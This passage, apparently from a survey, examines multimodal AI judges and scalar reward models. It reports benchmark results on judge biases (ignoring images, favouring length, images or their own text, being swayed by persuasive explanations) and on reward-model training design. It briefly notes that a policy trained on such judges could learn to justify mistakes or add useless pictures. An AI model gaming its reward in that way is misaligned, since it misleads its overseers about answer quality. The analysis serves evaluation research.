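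Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,200 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench 2. With nine votes, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained between 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 71.3% to 72.5%, amounts to about 14 more correct pairs for nine times the computation. Qwen3-VL models did not measurably improve.

This is probably because a judge's chance of being right differs greatly from pair to pair. Voting amplifies the verdict the judge gives most often on each pair. If it is right 70% of the time on one pair and 30% on another, five votes move those figures to about 84% and 16%, and the average remains 50%. A judge that is usually wrong on many pairs will lose accuracy with voting, which is a particular risk on VL-RewardBench's filtered pairs. Voting doesn't fix strict position bias either. If a judge always picks the first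 output and the order is random, each vote has a 50% chance of being right, and so does the majority.

### Reasoning, checklists and better instructions

Asking for more written reasoning has not reliably helped. Chen and colleagues added three reasoning steps, about the image and the instruction, before the usual analysis. This reduced hallucinations in the judgements but lowered agreement with people. On untied pairs, GPT-4V's agreement fell from 80.6% to 72.8% and Gemini's from 72.3% to 37.7%. They suggest that mistakes in the early steps, including the judge's own attempt to answer the question, carried over into the verdict.

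Newer models do better, but the results are still mixed. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of prompting two untrained Qwen3-VL models: a plain prompt, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a checklist, or rubric, written for each question. The 30B model uses about 3B of its parameters at a time. The last column is the average over five benchmarks, including two collections of user votes that the table doesn't list separately.

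| Judge and prompt | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MLLM-as-a-Judge | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, plain | 65.5% | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, reasoning | 60.2% | 72.5% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, checklist | 73.5% | 82.1% | 69.1% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, plain | 70.7% | 79.4% | 72.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, reasoning | 72.2% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 74.5% |
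| Qwen3-VL-32B, checklist | 72.5% | 83.0% | 68.9% | 75.1% |

Reasoning lowered the 30B model's average by 2.5 points and raised the 32B model's by about half a point. The effect may differ for models trained to reason at length before replying. On Hu and colleagues' reasoning pairs, GPT-5 scored 70.2% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 53.0%, a much bigger gap than on the other three tasks. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap may not be due to reasoning training.

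Each checklist item has a criterion, a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3. The judge gives an output no credit, half credit or full credit on each item, and a program adds up the weighted credits. The checklist helped both models on average, and it raised the 30B model to 74.9%, the same as GPT-5.4 with a plain prompt.

One of the researchers' examples asks how many planes are visible in a picture. The checklist gives the correct count a weight of 3 and each correctly named aircraft a weight of 1. An answer that says only "three" gets 3 points, while one that also names all three aircraft correctly gets 6, so the checklist rewards details the user didn't ask for. This may partly explain why both models agreed less with people on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs when they used checklists. The judge can also misapply an item, as in another example where it gave half credit for a fact the answer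 never mentioned.

The judge needs no training, but stronger models write its checklists, using human reference answers where Yu, Hong and colleagues trust them. A checklist can therefore include the fact that there are three planes, so the judge only has to compare the answer with that fact. Some of the improvement probably comes from the stronger models' better reading of the image. Checklists can be worthwhile for a developer with a fixed set of training questions, because each one can be reused for any number of outputs. They are less practical for best-of-N on new user requests, each of which would need a new checklist before the judge could start.

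Developers can also automate the search for better instructions. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a language model to improve the judge's prompt and reports that this works for three judges on four datasets. The judge's weights stay the same, but comparing prompts this way requires some examples with known preferences. A developer who has collected them already has a small amount of the data needed to train a reward model.

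## What untrained judges get wrong

An untrained judge can choose the wrong output because it misses a decisive detail in the image. It can also be swayed by something irrelevant to quality, such as length, or apply a different standard from the people who labelled the pair. Clearer instructions might correct the standard, but they won't help a judge that misreads the image.

### Missing details in the image

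Li, Wei and colleagues used the error tags on their VL-RewardBench pairs to see where judges went wrong. GPT-4o-mini chose the wrong answer on 67.9% of the pairs about whether an object was present. Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9% of the pairs about recognising things such as text, positions and scenes. The average error rate on the reasoning pairs was lower, at 41.8%. The researchers concluded that perception limits judges more than reasoning does.

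This comparison between perception and reasoning is unreliable because the benchmark filtered for hard pairs only in perception. Without the filter, the order reverses, and Gemini 1.5 Pro does better on perception. It was right on about 95% of random pairs from the datasets that supplied the perception pairs, but on only 64.2% of the reasoning pairs.

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison. Part of its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, tests whether judges notice errors in the steps leading to an answer. The researchers took correct solutions to visual questions, inserted one error into a copy of each, and left the final answer correct. GPT-4o preferred the clean version slightly less often when the error was visual (90.3% of pairs) than when it was logical (97.1%), but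 Gemini 2.5 Pro did not (99.2% and 97.5%). GPT-4o did worst on incidental slips such as misspellings and copying errors, at 70.2%. The test probably understates how hard visual errors are to catch, because an inserted error can contradict the rest of the solution, and a judge can notice that without looking at the image.

Perception is still a weakness of the newest models when they answer questions themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A Claude model classified the wrong answers from all 18 models and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted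 objects 23%. The 73% figure partly reflects the mix of questions, since 58% of the questions included an image.

When a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element 40% of the time. Extra reasoning did little for vision questions. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and counted a set only if the model answered all four correctly every time. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic sets, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision sets.

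*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) is a benchmark of 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of them, but every model tested failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions.

Both studies test how well models answer questions about images, and judging answers may be easier. An answer that mentions a rider directs the judge to that part of the image. But a model that miscounts the mugs will have difficulty judging which of two counts is right.

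### Failing to check the image

A judge may be able to see a detail and still not use it. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested this by having judges score answers from 1 to 10, then replacing part of the input and asking for a new score. If a black square replaces the photograph, an answer that describes the photograph no longer matches the input, so its score should fall. The researchers measured the fall as a share of the largest possible fall. A drop from 9 to 5 counts as 50%, because the lowest score is 1.

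| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68.0% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 62.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.1% | 27.7% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.9% | 16.0% | 99.2% |

All six judges gave much lower scores when the answer didn't fit the question, but several barely lowered them when it didn't fit the image. Weak visual perception can't explain this, since any of these models can tell a black square from a photograph.

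A judge might score answers generously when it cannot check them. To test this, Lee, Park and Im let three judges decline to give a score. GPT-5 mini declined in 17.2% of cases. In the cases that the three judges still scored, missing inputs affected their scores even less than when they could not decline.

Untrained judges may neglect the image partly because of their instructions. Common judging prompts list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) points out that a judge can assess all of these except accuracy from the text alone. It proposes measuring a judge's reliance on the image as its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. A judge that scored 70% with the image and 68% without it would be relying almost entirely on the text.

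*MJ1* (2026) offers another explanation. A judge's attention to the image fades as it writes a long analysis, so its final verdict depends mostly on text. The paper proposes having the judge describe the images first and then check each answer against that description. Lee, Park and Im tried a similar prompt on untrained judges, telling them to inspect each part of the input before scoring. Average reliability over their nine tests, where 1 is the best possible, rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for a Qwen3-VL-8B judge and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini.

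### Accepting plausible explanations

Answers often come with explanations, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 14 judges by changing only the explanation and keeping the image, question and answer fixed. The main set has 96 wrong and 84 right answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations.

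When wrong answers came without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of them on average. Adding a plain justification reduced this to 29.7%. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, had about the same effect. But generic filler text didn't make the judges more accepting, and an explanation taken from a different question made them reject more answers. The judges evidently responded to the explanation's content without checking it well enough against the image.

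Explanations also made the judges reject fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, but not clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. The gain on right answers nearly offset the loss on wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy would barely show the problem.

An untrained judge's extra leniency toward answers with explanations may cancel out when it compares two answers that both have one. This leniency is more of a concern in GRPO, where a judge may score each answer separately. If only some answers in a group include an explanation, those answers will tend to get higher rewards, and the policy could learn to justify its mistakes.

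### Reacting to length and to images in answers

Chen, Yao and colleagues also tested whether length sways judges. In one set of pairs, the right answer has short reasoning and the wrong one has long reasoning. In a second set, the right answer has the longer reasoning. A judge that ignored length would do about equally well on both. In a third set, the right answer has no reasoning and the wrong one has a full chain of reasoning. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

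| Judge | Right answer is short, wrong one long | Right answer is long, wrong one short | Right answer has no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 47.4% | 72.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 3.5% |

The GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 judges favoured long reasoning, while the Qwen3-VL judges favoured short reasoning, so a developer can't assume that every judge rewards length. However, Lee, Park and Im found that some judges strongly preferred a wordier version of an answer even though its meaning was the same.

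All six judges did far worse than chance when the right answer had no reasoning. These pairs came from questions that all the sampled models had failed, so the judges probably couldn't work out the answers either. They treated reasoning as evidence that an answer was correct. People might do the same if they couldn't check the answer.

Untrained judges can also favor answers that contain images. In the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some answers include sketches or edited pictures as part of the working, and others contain only text. Hu and colleagues looked at pairs with one answer of each kind. GPT-5 judged 88.2% of these pairs correctly when the better answer contained images, but only 38.9% when the better answer was text. The gap was 36.0 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, 27.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro.

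The usefulness of the pictures can't explain the gap. The labels depend on whether the answer and its reasoning are correct, and the pictures in the worse answers didn't make those answers correct. GPT-5 also judged text well enough when neither answer had images, with 76% to 80% accuracy. A policy that can draw and is trained on GPT-5's verdicts would probably learn to add pictures whether or not they helped.

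### Favouring their own and related models' text

If a judge rates its own captions above another model's, the captions may simply be better. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, separated the two possibilities with a method called Philautia-Eval. Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, and then all twelve scored all the captions. The researchers put the average scores in a table with a row for each writer and a column for each judge, and adjusted it in two steps:

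1. They rescaled each column to the same mean and spread, so that a generous judge no longer stood out from a strict one.
2. They rescaled each row in the same way, so that a good writer no longer stood out from a poor one.

The remaining values show how much higher or lower each judge rated a writer than the other judges did. A value of 2 means the judge's rating was two standard deviations above the average judge's.

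All twelve models rated their own captions above that average. When the judges also saw human-written reference captions, the gap was smallest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.49 standard deviations) and GPT-4o (0.55), and largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.64) and InternVL2.5-8B (3.02). The highest possible value with twelve judges is a little over 3, so InternVL's high ratings of its own captions accounted for most of the disagreement about them. However, a gap that is large in standard deviations can still mean that a judge added only a few points to its own scores.

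In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini, judging its own caption, gave it full marks. The invented beekeeper is the same kind of error as the invented motorcycle rider.

The bias extends to related models. Four models built on Qwen components tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training data. This may be because models give higher scores to text they would be likely to write themselves.

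Combining five judges lowered the value to 0.15, almost removing the bias. The combined scores matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o's alone. This method requires running five models for every caption, and the researchers used human ratings to choose the models and set their weights. The study covers only short captions, so the bias may be larger or smaller for longer answers.

Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different models, or labels a DPO dataset whose answers come from several models, as in the Silkie project. It matters less in best-of-N and GRPO, where the outputs being compared all come from the same policy, so a bonus for that policy's style raises every score by a similar amount and hardly changes the ranking.

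### Why two outputs from one model are harder to rank

Pairs of answers from a single policy pose a different problem, because the judge has fewer cues for telling them apart. Suppose one model writes the better answer 75% of the time when paired with a weaker model. A judge that recognised the stronger model's style and always picked its answer would score 75% on those pairs, but only 50% on pairs from the same model. To do better, it would have to find the actual mistake, which is hard because two attempts by one model often differ only in a detail.

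Two benchmarks show the gap. The first three rows below come from Hu and colleagues, and the last three from Chen, Yao and colleagues.

| Judge and task | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, generated images | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, generated images | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5, mixed text and images | 69.4% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, short reasoning | 73.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o, short reasoning | 54.9% | 63.6% |
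| Qwen3-VL-8B, short reasoning | 57.7% | 80.8% |

In the last three rows, every pair has one right and one wrong final answer, so the gap can't come from pairs of nearly equal quality. Qwen3-VL-8B looks like a good judge when the answers come from different models, but does little better than guessing when they come from the same model.

The gap is smaller for long reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.0% on same-model pairs and 72.5% on the others. This may be because only two models wrote the long answers, compared with four for the short ones, so style was a weaker clue. On Hu and colleagues' reasoning task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on same-model pairs (70.5%) than on the others (65.4%). That task includes the pairs that mix text and images, where the bias towards images may affect scores more than who wrote the answers.

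### Which errors shrink in larger and newer models

Larger and newer models perceive images more accurately. Li, Wei and colleagues found that counting errors fell from 74.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 55.9% for the 72B version. The improvement between generations can be larger. On M-JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the solution without the visual error in 54.8% of pairs, barely above chance, while the similarly sized Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 90.3%.

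Larger models don't reliably check the image more. When given a black image, Qwen2.5-VL-72B lowered its scores by 8.2% of the possible amount, compared with 14.1% for the 7B version. Newer models have improved unevenly. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than earlier Gemini models, but GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 19.2%. Both were leading models when they came out, so the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

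The bias towards images grew with size in Google's open Gemma 3 models. When the better answer was text, the 4B model chose it in 36% to 39% of mixed pairs, and the 27B model in about 10%. The smaller model was close to guessing on most pairs, so it may have been too weak to show a consistent preference. The bias has fallen among commercial models. GPT-4o chose the better text answer about 18% of the time, GPT-5 38.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro roughly 70%.

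Plausible explanations reduced open models' rejection of wrong answers the most, by about 20 points on average. Four of the six commercial models Cai and colleagues tested lost 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. But Luna was misled on a separate set of questions, so its resistance may not be general.

Accuracy on bare correct answers has risen from about 4% for GPT-4o to 20.6% for GPT-5 with reasoning, which is still far below chance. GPT-5 without reasoning scored 9.1%, so reasoning before the verdict seems to help here.

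### Applying a different standard

Sometimes a judge sees the image correctly and still disagrees with people, because the question has no single right answer. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Jury Duty* with 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half showing American settings and half Chinese ones. Each image came with an opinion question, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. A typical subject is convenience store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality, while people in mainland China often see it as fresh and reliable.

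Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every image. Ratings were consistent within each group, but the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture an image showed, so they disagreed about its merits rather than its contents.

The researchers then had six judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, rate the same images. On Chinese images, all six were closer to the Chinese group's ratings, differing from them by 0.94 points on average and from the American group's by 1.83. On American images, the judges were slightly closer to the American group, differing from its ratings by 0.87 points and from the Chinese group's by 1.10. The developer's country made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

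Lee, Sharma and colleagues report that the judges rarely give low scores and that they default to one cultural norm. Only 6% to 16% of the judges' ratings were a 1 or a 2. This shortage of low scores could explain much of the cultural default. Each group of annotators rated images of its own culture higher, so a judge that scores everything highly will agree with Chinese annotators about Chinese images and with American annotators about American ones.

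Even when told to answer as an American, five of the six judges gave Chinese images ratings closer to the Chinese group's than to the American group's, which suggests a cultural lean separate from their generosity. The judges also remained generous under this instruction. On images that the American group had rated 2 or lower, they gave such low ratings at most 27% of the time. Showing the judges five rated examples moved their ratings further from the American group's, even when the examples carried American ratings.

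The study doesn't show how often this problem arises in ordinary preference data, because the researchers chose questions likely to divide the two groups, and ten annotators can't represent two countries. It does show that a judge's agreement with people can depend on who labelled the data. A more capable model wouldn't fix this, because no single rating can match two groups that disagree.

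## Training a model to output a score

A developer with preference pairs can use them to train the model's weights as well as to change its prompt. The simplest result of this training is a scalar reward model, which gives each output a single score.

### Replacing the word-predicting layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the list has 3,584 entries. The model's last layer turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns Qwen2.5-VL-7B into a reward model by replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer multiplies each entry by a learned weight and sums the results, so it adds only about 3,600 parameters to a model of 7 billion.

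This scoring head usually reads the hidden state at the last token of the answer, because a token's state can't draw on later tokens and so only the last one can reflect the whole answer. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the states of all tokens. The choice seems to matter little when the backbone is trained along with the head. Yang and colleagues tried both on a 4B model, which averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks with the last token and 64.6% with the mean.

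Developers usually train the language model together with the head but freeze the image encoder, as all three of these teams did. Freezing preserves the visual abilities the encoder learned from far more data, but it also prevents preference training from making the encoder capture details it misses. For example, a reward model can learn to give an empty motorcycle seat more weight only if the encoder captures it.

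A standard scalar reward model scores each output separately, so it has no position bias. It also gives the same output the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so majority voting over repeated runs doesn't help. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it always ranks A above C.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair shows which output is better, but not what number either one deserves. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the missing link. As Lambert sets out, it assumes that every item has a hidden strength *p*, which is always positive, and that the probability of people preferring item *i* to item *j* is

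*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

With strengths of 3 and 1, people would prefer the first item 75% of the time. A neural network's output can be negative, so the reward model's score *r* stands for the logarithm of the strength, and *p* = eʳ. Putting this into the formula and dividing top and bottom by the first term gives

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)) = σ(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then searches for the weights that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over all pairs:

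loss = −log σ(*r*_better − *r*_worse)

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the answer that no one is riding the motorcycle, and 0.4 to the answer that includes an invented woman. The difference is 0.8, the preference probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The table shows other differences, and its last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly training on the pair pushes the two scores apart.

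| Better score minus worse score | Preference probability | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

Pairs that the model orders wrongly affect training the most, and pairs it orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect. This makes training efficient, but it also gives wrong labels a lot of influence. If the model rightly scores one answer 4 points above another but the annotator clicked the wrong button, that pair pushes the scores in the wrong direction with nearly the maximum force. Near-ties are also a problem, because training pushes the two scores apart even though the answers may be equally good. Wang, Wang and colleagues left out pairs with equal or nearly equal preferences for this reason.

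The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep widening the gaps between scores and fitting noise in the labels. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a text-only reward model with a 72B backbone performed best after a single pass through the data.

### What a score means

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 5.0 for one photograph isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1.2 for another, because the first photograph may have a higher constant. Zang and colleagues found that their model's average scores differed between kinds of task, such as general questions and reasoning.

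Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect best-of-N, which ranks outputs for a single prompt, or GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean. Applying a fixed threshold across prompts is riskier, because the constant can differ between them. Zang and colleagues nevertheless used low scores to find faulty examples in existing training data, including hallucinations, empty answers and questions that didn't match their images. Scores are evidently somewhat comparable across prompts, presumably because the same weights produce them all, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

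The constants also matter when a developer combines several reward models. They don't cause a problem when the scores are averaged, because they average to another constant. But they can distort the median or minimum. For example, the model with the lowest constant may always supply the minimum. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of *r*_better + *r*_worse, which pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

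### BaseReward's design tests

In September 2025, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the main design choices for a scalar reward model one at a time before building their own, BaseReward. By default, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200,000 preference pairs.

They began with the head. A deeper head stacks several layers, usually with an activation function between them. An activation function is a simple non-linear step, such as tanh or SiLU, that lets the head combine its inputs in more complicated ways. The VL-RewardBench column gives the macro average, and the next column gives the score for the hallucination category alone.

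| Scoring head | VL-RewardBench | Hallucination only | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 70.3% | 67.4% | 87.1% |
| 2 layers, no activation | 71.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| 2 layers, tanh | 73.7% | 76.7% | 90.1% |
| 2 layers, SiLU | 75.6% | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 3 layers, SiLU | 70.8% | 67.2% | 90.6% |
| 4 layers, SiLU | 68.6% | 63.4% | 88.2% |
| 5 layers, SiLU | 72.7% | 73.2% | 88.8% |

Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a single-layer head is worst and that two layers with SiLU are best. The first conclusion holds only on the MM-RLHF benchmark, since the four-layer head scored lower than the single layer on VL-RewardBench. The second is less certain than it looks from the table, because some of the differences between heads are probably due to chance in training. Two layers with no activation between them can express exactly the same functions as one, yet these two heads differ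 by 2.9 points on the MM-RLHF benchmark, which is about five of its 170 pairs. The scores also fall and then rise again as layers are added, which is hard to explain by depth.

Yang and colleagues repeated part of the test in 2026 on a different backbone, Molmo2-4B. Two layers with SiLU again came first, averaging 64.8% over six benchmarks, but a linear head averaged 64.0%. Tanh, the runner-up in the BaseReward test, came last with 60.5%. A two-layer SiLU head is a reasonable default, but a developer shouldn't expect a five-point gain from it.

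Two common corrections to the training didn't help either. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used lowered benchmark scores as its weight rose from 0 to 0.1. This doesn't show that the penalty fails at its original purpose, because benchmark accuracy depends only on differences within a pair and doesn't measure whether the constants are well placed. The other divides each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, to stop the model from favouring long answers. This works only for positive scores, because dividing a negative score by a larger number raises it towards zero. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine which scores are negative.

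The choice of backbone made a bigger difference than either correction. With the same training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.5% on the MM-RLHF benchmark, while InternVL3-8B, a similarly sized open model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 83.7%. InternVL3 did better on RewardBench, a text-only benchmark, with 84.0% to the Qwen model's 75.8%. The researchers chose the head design using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which may have slightly favoured Qwen models.

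A model's size mattered less than its family. Qwen2.5-VL scored 71.1% at 3B, 79.8% at 7B and 82.8% at 32B on VL-RewardBench, but all three sizes were within two points on the MM-RLHF benchmark. InternVL3 gained only one point on each benchmark between 2B and 8B. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that models under 10B are a good choice when computing power is limited.

The final BaseReward model uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a two-layer SiLU head and the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Its 2.8 million training pairs come from the seven datasets that did best in separate tests, and training ran on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. BaseReward scored 82.2% overall on VL-RewardBench and 91.8% on the MM-RLHF benchmark. Combining it with a second reward model built on Qwen2-VL-7B raised these scores to 84.4% and 92.9%. In a related test, a plain average of two models' scores did at least as well as averages weighted by each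 model's accuracy or confidence on held-out pairs.

### What other scalar reward models change

Zang and colleagues (January 2025) trained IXC-2.5-Reward with the standard loss but removed pairs in which the better answer was much longer than the worse one, so that the model wouldn't learn to equate length with quality. When they lifted this restriction, the policy they trained with the reward model scored higher on open-ended benchmarks. They attribute the gain to the benchmarks' use of judges such as GPT-4o, which favour long answers.

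Skywork-VL Reward followed in May 2025 with the simplest architecture of the group. Its training pairs include long answers from reasoning models, which earlier reward models had evaluated poorly. It was trained first on pairs with images, then on a mix of image and text-only pairs at a tenth of the learning rate.

VL-MDR, which *Learning What Matters* introduced in April 2026, changes the output. A single number can't show whether an answer lost points for a miscounted object or for bad reasoning, so VL-MDR scores answers on 21 dimensions, including object counting, object location, geometry and privacy. It works in four steps:

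1. From the image and question alone, one part of the head predicts which dimensions are relevant and keeps the top three.
2. A second part scores the answer on each dimension.
3. A third part, which also reads only the image and question, decides how much each of the three should count.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the three scores.

VL-MDR also uses a different loss. For each pair, the loss is zero once the better answer's score exceeds the worse one's by a margin of 0.3, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps decreasing as the gap widens. VL-MDR also trains on tied answers, which Skywork-VL Reward leaves out, using a separate term that draws their scores together.

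The paper tests these changes by training several versions on the same 200,000 pairs. The version that output one score reached 64.6% on VL-RewardBench, and the full version reached 70.8%. A version with 21 scores but no labels for which answer was better on each dimension reached 68.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without those labels. Keeping all the dimensions instead of picking the relevant ones lowered the result by about one point.

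The breakdown shows which dimension lowered an answer's reward. But a score labelled "object counting" may not measure counting, because the labels for each dimension came from three prompted models, which may count badly themselves.

Four scalar reward models built on 7B backbones have quite different strengths on VL-RewardBench. BaseReward's figures come from its own paper, and those for the other three come from *Learning What Matters*.

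| Reward model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 80.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.8% | 79.8% | 60.9% | 68.8% |
| VL-MDR | 71.3% | 75.2% | 69.1% | 71.8% |
| BaseReward | 68.6% | 92.2% | 81.8% | 80.9% |

IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward have almost the same average score, but they differ by more than 14 points on both hallucination and general requests. A developer who wants to reduce hallucinations would do better to compare their hallucination scores than their averages.

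The hallucination scores are probably also too high. All four models were trained partly on RLAIF-V, a public preference dataset, and Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 usable pairs overlap with it. Models they had fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. The advantage disappeared on the remaining pairs. A gain of 16 to 20 points on a quarter of the benchmark would add four or five points to a model's overall accuracy.

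Yang and colleagues put all the candidate answers to a prompt into one sequence, which the reward model scores in a single pass. The loss treats picking the best candidate as a multiple-choice question, and for two candidates it is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. This method raised the average over six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% on Molmo2-4B, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% on Qwen3-VL-4B. It also brings back a risk of position bias, because the model can use earlier answers when scoring later ones but not the reverse. The researchers shuffled the answers during training to counter this.

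### A scoring head with no preference labels

Training changes billions of weights in all these reward models, so it is hard to tell how much of their skill comes from preference training and how much the backbone already had. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to separating the two by freezing the whole backbone, a Qwen3-VL model, and training only a linear head. For the 2B model, the head has 2,048 parameters, too few to store knowledge about images, so it can only pick out a pattern already present in the hidden states.

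A program made the training pairs from captions that people wrote for images, so no one labelled preferences. The better output in each pair is the original caption, and the worse output is usually an altered copy. About two-thirds of the copies differ only in a few words for colour, number, size or position. For example, a red fence might become blue. Other copies end with part of another image's caption, or have their sentences shuffled and some dropped. In a small share of pairs, the worse output is another image's caption. The program can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

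Small edits keep the author, style and, mostly, the length the same, so the head has to rely on the facts. A head trained instead to prefer human captions to the model's own captions of the same images scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and the captions it chose had more hallucinations than randomly chosen ones. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing. Training only on mismatched captions from other images also failed, even though the trained model told those pairs apart 99% of the time, because matching a caption's topic to an image is too easy to teach anything about accuracy.

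The head's position mattered more than its training settings. The best layer was 4 layers below the top in the 2B model, 6 below in the 4B, and 12 below in the 8B and 32B. On the 4B model, moving the head from the last layer to the best one added 5.8 points on the five Multimodal RewardBench categories the researchers used for such comparisons. They don't establish why, but a model's last layers work towards predicting the next word, and information about whether a caption is accurate may be less useful for that.

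The researchers chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, which has human-checked labels. The method therefore relies on some human judgement, and its scores on that benchmark are less informative than those on the other two.

The 32B head scored 72.4% overall on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o. Most of this came from hallucination pairs, where it scored 81.0%. On general requests it scored 47.5%, no better than guessing, as expected for a head trained only on caption comparisons. On Multimodal RewardBench 2 it averaged 59.9%, level with GPT-4o at 59.7%, but the same 32B backbone scored 64.6% when prompted as a judge.

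The head thus outscored an old model, GPT-4o. A fairer test would compare the head with the same backbone, prompted as a judge. The table compares the heads with Yang and colleagues' results for prompted Qwen3-VL models, using macro averages for VL-RewardBench.

| Backbone | VL-RewardBench, head | VL-RewardBench, prompted | Multimodal RewardBench, head | Multimodal RewardBench, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
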